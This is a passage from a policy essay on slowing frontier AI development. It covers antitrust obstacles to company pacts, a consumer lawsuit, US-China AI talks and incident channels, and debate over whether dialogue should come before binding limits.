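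None of these proposals changes the incentives that undermined earlier promises. A company that exceeded the limit first would gain a lead, and the others could only complain or follow. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind, but that is true only if careless companies obey them too. A law could force them to within one country. The closest international equivalents are controls on chips and market access, and neither proposal ties its limit to them.

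### Antitrust law

An agreement between competing AI developers to limit their pace would hold back their products, and such agreements are highly suspect under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement that does nothing but restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits, and people harmed by one can claim three times their losses. Courts also give little weight to an agreement's good purpose. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe structures.

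AI companies met this problem almost immediately. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, basing their complaint on the companies' public statements. They argue that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A lawsuit makes executives more careful about what they say to one another, even though it does not prove that an agreement exists.

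The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view that they want to keep rivals out. The head of the Federal Trade Commission also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking are the current leaders and a freeze would protect their position, but that doesn't mean the danger is invented.

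Others think antitrust law already leaves room for companies to coordinate on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether existing principles can separate genuine safety work from collusion. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies have more options than the dispute over a waiver suggests. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and a 1984 law limits damages for joint research that companies register with the government. Companies may also lobby together for a law that sets a limit, and if it passes, they need no agreement among themselves.

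Sharing a test method or a warning about an incident restricts nobody's sales, so companies can probably do both with ordinary legal advice. Agreeing not to train a model carries much more legal risk. Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that companies could adopt individually, which may reduce that risk, though a court could still infer an agreement from carefully matched promises. Individual adoption also weakens the limit, because a company that has promised nothing to its rivals can change its mind without breaking a deal.

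### Washington and Beijing

Governments can make agreements that antitrust law would forbid companies to make, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, have started talking. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not describe them, and China's account of the talks called for keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

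American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement required little of either side, since neither was known to be planning otherwise and outsiders could not verify it.

An incident channel is more likely to work, because it is closer to a coordination problem. If an AI agent run by an American company accidentally attacked a Chinese bank, both governments would benefit from learning quickly that it was an accident. But a government can always refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government might also use the channel to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction. Regular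 test calls would at least show that the line works, and an agreed list of what counts as an incident would make it easier to notice when a government stays silent about one.

Limits on the pace of AI development would need much more than the Shenzhen talks have produced so far. The 2015 cyber agreement between the United States and China temporarily changed conduct when it had a clear prohibition, private companies that could detect violations, and the threat of American sanctions. The talks have produced none of these for AI.

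### Is it worth talking first?

Supporters of dialogue can point to the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer, which required no cuts in any chemical and mostly committed governments to research and exchange information. Two years later, governments used it to agree the Montreal Protocol. On this view, officials who know one another and have already agreed on terms and tests can move fast when a crisis makes governments willing to act. The rapid treaty after Chernobyl supports the same point, because the IAEA already existed and could host the negotiations. AI might produce such a crisis without warning, and agreeing beforehand on the meaning of terms such as "incident" would save time.

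The 1992 climate convention followed the same method but achieved much less, because it had neither cheap substitutes nor a trade ban to build on. There is also less time to coordinate on AI. If OpenAI's scores are a fair guide, participants who take three years to settle the terms of a dialogue will be discussing models that companies replaced long before.

Critics add that talks give companies cover. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. OpenAI faced a similar charge in April over an earlier set of policy ideas. Fortune (2026) quoted Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, who considered the ideas a real improvement and liked those on audits and incident reports. But he contrasted them with OpenAI executives'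 links to a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

A forum that gives companies political cover is a problem mainly when it replaces a rule that lawmakers would otherwise have passed, and this can be checked. For example, a company that publicly supports limits can also publish its position on each bill that would impose them. Governments can set a deadline for a dialogue to produce something specific, such as a shared test or a working incident line, and continue work on their own laws in the meantime.
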